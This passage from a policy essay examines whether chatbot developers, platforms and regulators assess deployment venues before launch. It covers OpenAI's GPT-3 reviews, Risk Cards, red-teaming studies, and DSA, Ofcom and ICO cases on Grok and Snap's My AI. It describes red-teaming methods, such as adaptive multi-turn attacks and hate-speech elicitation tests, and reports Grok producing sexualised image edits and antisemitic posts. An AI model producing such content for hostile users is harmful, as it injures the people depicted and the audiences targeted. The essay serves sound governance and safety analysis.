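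| Meta, frontier framework | No | No | Yes, on capability | The rules |
| xAI, risk framework | Mentions consumer apps and business access | No | Yes, mainly on capability | The rules and some results |
| Microsoft, template | Asks for it | Asks how, not how often | Yes, if reviewers withhold approval | The blank form |

The remaining test is whether someone wrote the assessment before launch, which is hard for outsiders to check. Developers evaluate models before releasing them but can publish the results later. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in 2025, and xAI published the one for Grok 4 about six weeks after release.

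None of the six passes the third test. Microsoft's template comes closest to a venue risk assessment. Teams have to describe how and where they will deploy the system, who has a stake in it, and how misuse could affect those people. A team completing it for a chatbot like Tay would have had to address trolls on Twitter. But "users may try to elicit offensive content" would be an acceptable answer, even though it applies equally to a closed test and a public feed. Microsoft publishes the blank template, but outsiders rarely see a completed one.

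Naming the platforms where a model is available is easier than assessing them, and a list of names doesn't show what the developer expects to happen on each one. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro lists the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and several services for developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* names ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex and the developer interface.

Some companies test more than their own policies require. Although its 2025 policy required neither test, Anthropic compared Claude's behaviour in the company's app and through the developer interface, and placed a vending machine run by Claude in a newsroom.

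### Thresholds for capability

The power to stop a launch usually depends on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This triggered stricter safeguards, even for use inside OpenAI. The company encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use of tools, and initially limited who could use it.

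A capability rating applies to a model wherever it is deployed. When OpenAI put Astra into email and Slack, it kept the "Critical" rating and referred readers to the main card for the evidence. OpenAI did check that its misuse monitors still worked. They blocked 92% of test requests for exploit development and red teaming in both dots and Codex. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex.

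This approach is mostly right for the gravest harms, since people who want dangerous help can ask for it in private. But capability thresholds do much less to prevent the failures that have followed public launches. Tay couldn't have helped anyone build a weapon, and Darth Vader's slur required no dangerous knowledge. xAI published its framework in August 2025, four months before Grok began undressing people in photographs on X. The framework's main numerical limits required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Grok could have met both limits and still produced all of those pictures.

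The same framework partly addresses venue. xAI wrote that it could add controls depending on the type of user, such as consumers on mobile apps or businesses using the developer interface. It did not commit to doing so, and its examples leave out the public reply account, where the trouble occurred.

OpenAI's more recent documents follow a similar pattern. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and its threat modelling includes biological and chemical threats. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safety work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal and external deployment have different audiences, but the outline puts everything outside the company under a single heading.

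### When OpenAI reviewed each use

OpenAI once judged venues much more directly. When it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it controlled who got access and required developers to get its approval before launching a product to the public. Its guidelines treated open-ended chatbots and many social media uses as higher risk. A tool that summarised documents for a company's own staff was much easier to get approved than a bot that talked to strangers about anything.

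OpenAI could use the review to stop a product. In 2021 The Register reported that OpenAI had cut off Project December, a service where people could design and talk to their own chatbots, including imitations of dead relatives. OpenAI had asked its creator, Jason Rohrer, to restrict open-ended chat, add a filter and monitor conversations. Rohrer refused, partly because he considered the conversations private.

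Approving one venue didn't prevent use in another. OpenAI could examine Philosopher AI, a website that answered questions using GPT-3, but in October 2020 a stranger connected a Reddit account to it and chose the forum where the account would post. The account posted on that forum, one of Reddit's largest, for about a week, roughly once a minute at times, before anyone exposed it. Philosopher AI's developer then blocked it.

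Scale was a bigger problem. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. A small team can review 300 applications, but probably not 30,000, especially if developers keep changing their products. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, though it still reviewed products before launch. A year later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find policy violations.

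Monitoring catches misuse that reviewers fail to imagine. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had worried a great deal about political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A review would probably have missed some of this misuse. But monitoring detects an attack only after somebody has tried it, which is too late if the first successful attack appears on a public feed.

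OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, about three weeks after dropping registration. Its models had become better at refusing harmful requests since 2020, so the old caution may have been out of date. Still, the earlier review had an advantage that later arrangements lack, because the company judging the venue was not the company that wanted to launch there. OpenAI earned money from approved products, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it had less at stake in any single launch than the product's developer.

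### Methods a developer could use

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for deciding whether to release a conversational system. It describes three kinds of failure: a chatbot may produce harmful content itself (the "Tay effect"), agree with a user's harmful statement, or give unsafe advice in an emergency as if it were an expert. The paper recommends that before release, developers write down the intended use and audience, imagine the possible effects, investigate them, and consult people outside the team. The remaining steps cover policies for use, openness with users, and ways to improve the system from feedback.

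A separate step in their method covers audience, and it would prompt a developer to notice that a public feed includes teenagers. They leave the final decision to judgement, partly because researchers often have to decide while the effects are still uncertain. That is realistic, but it means two developers could follow the same steps and reach opposite conclusions about the same feed.

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) presents a more mechanical method for systems that look up documents before they answer. It catalogues 38 attacks and 41 risks drawn from 43 publications. A developer describes a deployment by six properties: the type of system, who can add documents, how exposed the network is, whether the system remembers conversations, where the model runs, and whether it can take actions. Simple rules then remove some risks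 from the list and mark others as more or less serious.

Suppose Ladle handles only text, has no memory, can't take actions, looks up recipes in its developer's own collection, and uses a model in the cloud. The rules remove six of the 41 risks. Of the 35 that remain, four become less likely because outsiders can't add recipes, and three become more serious because another company runs the model.

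The result is the same for the private app and the public reply bot. Nouyep and colleagues distinguish public, internal and isolated networks, but their rules remove risks only for isolated ones. Their method has no property for the audience or for who sees the output. The result would change if Ladle also searched old posts on the social network for recipes. Anyone could then add to its documents, so the four poisoning risks would return to their normal level. The method is therefore useful for checking what a system reads, but it can't predict how many people will attack it. The researchers have not yet tried it on a live product.

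### Risk Cards for a public reply bot

Derczynski and colleagues propose a slower method that suits a public bot better. Each Risk Card describes one risk, who it could harm, and what has to happen before it does harm, and includes a sample prompt with a harmful answer. An assessor picks the cards that fit the deployment and tests the system against each one.

Ladle's developer would first define the deployment as an account on a public social network that, whenever anyone tags it, reads the thread and then answers cooking questions. The developer would also record the exact model and settings. Testers should use a hidden copy of the account, because tests through a bare developer interface would leave out the thread.

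Anyone with an account can use Ladle, including teenagers. Users expect a quick answer or a joke, and they will enter both their own words and other people's. All replies will be public, some people will cook from them, and the developer will probably take the blame if one is wrong.

These answers determine which cards matter. The published card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack and legal harm to the publisher, who is at risk only if they publish the text without disowning it. On the feed, that publisher is the developer's own account. A card about revealing the system prompt matters less, since a cooking bot's instructions are unlikely to contain valuable secrets. The developer would also need a card for dangerous advice, such as advice about how long garlic keeps in oil.

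The developer then chooses the assessors. Derczynski and colleagues want people with relevant expertise, and consider members of a group the best judges of stereotypes about it. Ladle would also need a food-safety specialist and a few people who know the jokes on that network. The assessors test by hand, vary their wording, repeat the same prompt and record both failures and successes. The researchers prefer this to automated scoring because classifiers make mistakes, go out of date and keep assessors from learning how the system fails.

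Suppose the assessors make 2,000 attempts to get hate speech and succeed three times. Risk Cards don't include the number of attackers, so the developer has to add that itself to turn this result into a forecast. With the earlier invented figure of 900,000 hostile attempts a month, this rate would mean about 1,350 failures a month. With only three successes to go on, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 280 to 3,900. Real attackers may also be more or less skilled than the assessors.

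If the developer had agreed in advance to accept no more than ten such failures a month, it couldn't launch. Restricting the account to approved users might cut the attempts to 9,000, but that would still leave about 14 failures, so the developer would also have to improve the model or the filters. A memo recording all this would pass the first four tests for a venue risk assessment, and it would pass the fifth if the developer published it. The forecast might be wrong by a factor of ten, but the developer could correct it within days of a limited launch.

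### What red teamers leave out

People who write hostile prompts to test models rarely begin with a description of the venue. For their study of red teaming practice, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 people who had worked on public collections of such prompts, invited 76 and interviewed 22. Twelve had created their own collections, and ten had reused existing ones.

Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts and judged success by how many different failures they found. Nineteen tested only single messages, although attacks often work better over a conversation. People who reused a collection usually inherited its definition of harm. The researchers often found that nobody had asked whom a risk would affect.

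One interviewee began with the venue, asking whether the system was for an insurance company or some other customer before choosing prompts. Others had good reasons to use standard prompts. Using the same prompts as earlier researchers makes results comparable, and a developer with dozens of products can't commission a new set for each.

The study provides limited evidence about the largest companies. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed. Company red teams may well pay more attention to context. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. Separate tests for users under 18 covered six subjects, including eating disorders and emotional reliance.

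Even these tests don't estimate how often failures will happen in use. OpenAI warns that its tests for teenagers use difficult cases and don't represent typical use. Testers also choose how many attempts the attacker gets. A developer could base that number on the attempts it expects in a venue, which would make the test reflect the planned launch with little extra work.

### Reviews that nobody outside can see

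A company may have assessed a venue without publishing the assessment. OpenAI describes its public account of the safeguards for dots as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report. The full report informed what its Safety Advisory Group recommended and its leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. That report could contain a careful forecast of attacks through Slack. Companies also have an ordinary legal reason for silence, because a memo predicting 1,350 slurs a month would be damaging evidence in court.

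Outsiders have no reason to trust a review they can't see, because they can't tell whether the developer forecast hostile use carefully, carelessly or not at all. Even an honest developer may underestimate hostile use if nobody compares its forecasts with what happened.

OpenAI says it withholds details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold how a filter works, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attacks a company expects. Knowing that OpenAI expects, say, 10,000 hostile emails a week would hardly help an attacker. A company that considers even the forecast too sensitive could publish it a few months after launch, next to the actual count. OpenAI has already done this for ordinary misbehaviour, when it compared its predictions for new ChatGPT models with what the models did after release.

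A company that won't publish its assessment could still show it to an outside auditor or a regulator. X's risk reports under EU law and Snap's assessment of My AI both exist because a law required them.

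## What platform owners and the law require before launch

A developer launching a chatbot on someone else's platform needs the owner's permission, so the owner can ask about hostile users before any reach the chatbot. Valve, X and Meta all have rules about AI on their platforms, but for different reasons.

Valve runs Steam, the largest store for PC games. Since January 2024 it has asked developers whether a game includes "live-generated" content, meaning anything an AI model produces while someone is playing. Those who say yes must describe the guardrails that stop the model from producing illegal material. Players can report illegal output from inside the game. When Valve introduced the rules, it said it would not accept live-generated adult-only sexual content.

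Valve's pre-release questions are fairly close to a venue risk assessment. The developer answers in writing, Valve can refuse the game, and customers can read much of the answer on the game's store page. Valve's motive also seems to be safety and its own legal risk, since it has no rival chatbot to protect. But Valve doesn't ask how many players will try to break the AI character. Its question about guardrails covers only illegal content, so it wouldn't cover a Darth Vader character who swears.

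X's automation rules let a bot reply only to people who have asked for a reply, for example by tagging it. Developers of bots that write their replies with AI also need X's prior written approval. The rule against unrequested replies mainly prevents spam. X could make the approval requirement serve safety by checking how a bot handles hostile threads, but the requirement also lets X decide whether a competitor of Grok may reply on X.

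WhatsApp's rule on AI chatbots has little to do with safety. From 15 January 2026, Meta barred companies from using WhatsApp's business interface if an AI assistant was their main product. Meta said these chatbots strained its systems and that it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots, while Meta AI stayed. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation. In March 2026, Meta said it would readmit rivals in Europe for a year if they paid a fee.

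The rule would probably keep Ladle off WhatsApp, because the chatbot is its developer's whole product. A supermarket could probably offer the same chatbot to its shoppers there. The risk of a dangerous answer about garlic would be the same in both cases.

A platform's rules provide no independent check when its owner also makes the chatbot. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, notes that xAI bought X in March 2025, so a single company built Grok and decided where on X it could post. Meta likewise needs nobody's permission to put Meta AI in WhatsApp. Outside checks on these launches must come mainly from the law.

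| Rules | Who must assess | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Every year, and before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on risk | The Commission, and later the public |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Search services, and services where users share things with one another | At the start, and before a significant change | The regulator. The largest services publish a summary |
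| Data protection law (UK) | Anyone planning a high-risk use of personal data | Before the use begins | The regulator, if it asks |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Before the model goes on the market | The Commission's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |

### The European duty to assess first

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. They must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and whether people could make it worse by deliberately manipulating the service. This comes closer to requiring an estimate of hostile use than anything in the developers' published rules.

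The law doesn't define a "critical impact", so the platform decides whether a new function needs an assessment before launch. If it decides wrongly, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*, a legal commentary, argues that what matters is whether the platform could have foreseen the harm, and that fake pornographic images were already a widely discussed risk of image generators.

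An image editor in a public reply feed would count under almost any sensible reading. Small changes are harder to judge. The update behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 restored some old instructions, and engineers change such instructions all the time. A company couldn't write a full report before every such change, but it could first test the new version on a few hundred hostile threads.

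The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on the platform, and whether X carried out a separate assessment before that deployment and sent it to the Commission, as the law requires for functions with a critical impact (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised".

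The investigation had not led to a decision by 3 December 2026, more than ten months later. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's remedies for other breaches, as reported in Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Those breaches concerned matters such as X's paid verification badges, so the settlement doesn't resolve the Grok case. The Commission took about two years to fine X €120 million for those breaches. If the Grok case takes as long, the decision will come about two years after the pictures, though it could still make other platforms more careful before they launch.

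### Whether Grok belongs to X

The DSA covers a platform's service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", but doesn't define "related systems". Yaşar argues Grok probably qualifies. Users can open it from a tab on X, tag it in a thread and post its pictures directly. When xAI bought X, Musk said the two companies would combine their data, models and staff. Under the law's preamble, platforms should also consider any system that may contribute to the risks.

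The opposing case is also reasonable. Lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly for platforms that carry other people's posts, and they had in mind algorithms that choose which posts and advertisements to show. Yaşar concedes that content produced by the platform itself fits awkwardly into this scheme. The EU also has a separate law for AI models, the AI Act, so X could argue that lawmakers meant that law to cover Grok's model.

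Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and three variants of Grok. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. On this view, the label matters little for the public reply account, though it may affect how deep the assessment has to go. Yaşar argues that if Grok is a related system, X must also examine the model that makes the images, and may have to change it.

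The separate Grok app is a harder case because people can make images there without opening X. The Commission has avoided this problem by limiting its investigation to Grok's functions on X. The investigation therefore excludes the app, where reporters say Grok kept making explicit images after X had restricted the public account.

### What X told the Commission

Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok. The last report probably came too early to cover the photo edits of late December 2025, but when it was produced, Grok had already been answering in public for months and had praised Hitler that July. On protecting minors, according to Vergnolle, the reports dealt mostly with checking users' ages and controlling minors' access, which doesn't protect a child whose photograph an adult edits.

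Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that X's 2026 report acknowledged AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. However, X treated such images mostly as material that people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

The two findings are compatible if Vergnolle's three reports are those for 2023 to 2025. The Commission counted four annual reports from Meta by December 2026. X came under the same duties on the same day in 2023, so it should also have produced four. If so, X left Grok out of the first three and described the danger in general terms in the fourth, a few months after its own account had posted millions of sexualised images.

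Where a picture comes from determines what the platform can do about it. X can only detect and remove pictures made with other tools after someone uploads them, but it can refuse requests for Grok to make them. A report that assumes the pictures come from other tools is therefore likely to leave out refusal, the most effective remedy.

Yaşar recounts that X first blamed users for the episode, then within two weeks admitted "lapses in safeguards". X later claimed to have taken all reasonable steps, but neither the admission nor this claim explains why it left Grok out of its risk reports.

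### ChatGPT, Roblox and the rules for models

When Yaşar wrote in January 2026, the Commission had not designated any chatbot in its own right for the DSA's strictest duties. Later that year it designated ChatGPT and Roblox, a platform where users build games and play those made by others. The duty to assess harm to minors is especially relevant to Roblox because many of its users are children.

Designation depends on how many users a service already has, so it can't apply to the service's first launch. ChatGPT had been public for more than three years when it was designated. OpenAI may still have to assess the next major function before launching it, but a start-up can release a new chatbot to its first 40 million European users without an assessment. If Ladle appeared as a reply bot on X, the duty to assess would fall on X, and a cooking bot with a million users would hardly have a critical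 impact on X's risks.

The AI Act applies to models wherever people use them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the Act. Developers who sign the code agree to take deployment into account, including how they will release the model, how many people will use it, what tools it can reach and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. Their tests should also match the expected conditions of use, such as the tools the model will have.

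However, the code mainly concerns a few very large risks, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. A developer could assess these risks once for all its venues and never consider what happens when strangers can tag the model in a public thread. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The two laws may also leave a gap. According to Yaşar, the AI Act's preamble presumes that a model embedded in a very large platform meets the Act's systemic-risk duties, because the DSA already covers it, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. That works only if the platform includes the model in its DSA assessment. If X leaves Grok out, xAI could point to X's risk assessment and X could point to xAI's, but neither assessment would cover the public reply account.

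The EU has also taken a more direct approach by banning AI "nudification" tools from the start of December 2026. A ban covers both public and private venues and doesn't require anyone to predict how many people will misuse the tool. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve more than properly enforcing the old ones would. A ban also works only for something nearly everyone agrees is wrong, whereas most of what people get chatbots to say in public is merely embarrassing or offensive.

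### The British rules and the case against X

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services of any size to update their risk assessments before making any significant change, a lower threshold than the DSA's "critical impact". The duty to assess illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the duty to assess risks to children in July 2025, so both were in force when X began offering to alter people's photographs.

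Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine, among other questions, whether X had updated its assessments before making significant changes. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Act covers only some of Grok's venues. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can't interact with one another through it, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, an image it makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

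Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks regulation, summarises this too broadly as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. Sharing such an intimate image of an adult without consent was already illegal under British law, and on 6 February 2026 it also became illegal to create one or ask someone to create one. The new law applies to the person who makes the request and doesn't require the developer to assess anything.

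Ladle's private version would probably fall outside the Act. The public reply bot would post on a social network that the Act covers, so the network would have to deal with any illegal answers. But one more bot account is hardly a significant change to a social network, so probably nobody would have a duty under the Act to assess Ladle before launch, even in its riskiest venue.

Ofcom read X's paperwork and, according to Digital Policy Alert, also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March 2026, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. Such tests could show whether Grok still fulfilled harmful requests, whatever X had written in its assessment. The findings about Grok in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) probably come from the Reuters reporters' tests, not this audit.

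On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the duties on illegal content, including the risk assessment. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, under specific conditions not directly linked to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the duties concerning children without making findings on them. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

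Ofcom, which has the power to demand documents, had spent nine months on the case without saying publicly whether X had assessed the change in advance. Ofcom has to give X a fair hearing, which takes time. But it is simple to establish whether a written assessment existed before a certain date, and Ofcom could do that long before deciding whether the assessment was good enough.

### Snap's five assessments of My AI

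UK law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its review of how Snap assessed its chatbot, My AI. *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) shows that Snap had been considering a generative AI feature since January 2023. Snap completed its first assessment on 24 February, three days before subscribers got the chatbot, and a second on 13 April, six days before everyone else did. Two more followed in May.

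Snap at first declined to share its assessment with the ICO informally, calling it a "live document". After the ICO formally demanded it in May, Snap sent the latest version and then redacted copies of the earlier three. The ICO objected to the redactions, and Snap handed over complete copies of all four in June.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) quotes the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, describing "a worrying failure" to identify the risks to children and other users. The ICO's provisional view was that Snap had not properly described what it did with people's data, considered how generative AI changed the risks, assessed the danger of targeting teenagers with advertising, or explained why it had removed a warning against sharing confidential information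 with its chatbot, My AI. The ICO could have ordered Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it produced an adequate assessment.

All four assessments also rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and recorded that Snap accepted it. By law, a company that finds a high remaining risk must consult the regulator before it starts, and Snap had not done so. Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said the team had judged the risk to be medium in February, recorded it wrongly, and copied the error into each new version. The ICO noted some inconsistency in Snap's explanations but accepted this one.

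Even if that is true, it suggests that nobody at Snap used the document to make decisions. A team that relied on it would probably have noticed its high risk rating for teenagers, especially just before opening the chatbot to all of them.

Limiting My AI to subscribers evidently did not keep teenagers out. Between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only subscribers had it, about 35.5% of its daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. In April, the month Snap opened it to everyone, that age group made up about 13% of monthly users. Daily and monthly figures are not directly comparable, but the restricted launch gave Snap a smaller and probably younger audience.

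Snap sent the ICO a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023. In it, Snap described in much more detail how the system used data, considered what was new about generative AI, and examined the risks to teenagers separately. For each risk, it listed the measures meant to reduce it and explained how much they would help. The ICO was satisfied and closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an enforcement notice.

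The ICO judged Snap's compliance as of November 2023, almost nine months after the launch, and made no final ruling on the assessments Snap had relied on when it released My AI. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) urged companies to address those risks before releasing products. A company that looked only at the outcome of Snap's case might conclude that it could launch with a weak assessment and improve it if the regulator complained.

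Still, the case produced a better assessment less than seven weeks after the provisional notice. It also shows how much a company's assessment depends on the regulator's standard. The ICO asked about personal data, so an assessment could fully satisfy it without estimating how many people would try to trick the chatbot, a danger Snap had acknowledged at launch.

### How much the mandatory reports reveal

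Lawsuits offer an unusual way to check companies' risk reports, because courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the DSA reports of Meta and TikTok with documents from American cases about harm to young users. They found that the reports mostly listed safety features without evidence that they worked. Often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits and parental controls.

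Meta accurately predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. A regulator who read only that the platforms offered such tools could not have known either fact.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* found much the same at Snap and YouTube. Only 0.33% of teenage Snapchat users were enrolled in Family Center, the company's main tool for parents. Parents also use Family Center to restrict My AI, so that safeguard could have protected only about one teenager in 300. YouTube's staff wrote in 2025 that they did not know whether features such as bedtime reminders worked, because they had not looked into it very deeply.

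These comparisons are limited because people suing the companies made many of the documents public and had every reason to pick the most damaging ones. The documents also concern American users, whereas the reports cover Europe, and they deal with compulsive use rather than attacks on chatbots. But the enrolment and usage figures are hard to dismiss as selective quotation, and a company that measures how many teenagers use a reminder could surely count how many people try to attack its chatbot.

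The 2026 reports cover AI in more detail. Scott and Jahangir found that Google had added risks such as people using AI to think about suicide, and growing signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Without the total number of AI-generated videos on TikTok, nobody can tell whether it labelled nearly all of them or a small fraction.

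Outside auditors also examine the platforms every year, and they sometimes disagree with the companies. Pornhub argued in its 2026 report that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. According to Scott and Jahangir, its auditor rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit was evidently independent, but Pornhub still had not changed its policy a year after the first bad rating.

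The reports are useful even when they contain little. Outsiders only know that X left Grok out of three assessments because the law required X to publish them.

Regulators have also begun to judge the quality of risk assessments. On 6 October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had failed in its duties to assess illegal content and risks to children (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)). Two months later, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity or probability of scam advertisements and had paid too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

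Meta can still contest this finding, and the case is about advertisements rather than chatbots. But if the Commission upholds it, a platform will have to study how its attackers work and how often they are likely to succeed. For a public reply bot, that would mean estimating how many hostile requests it will receive.
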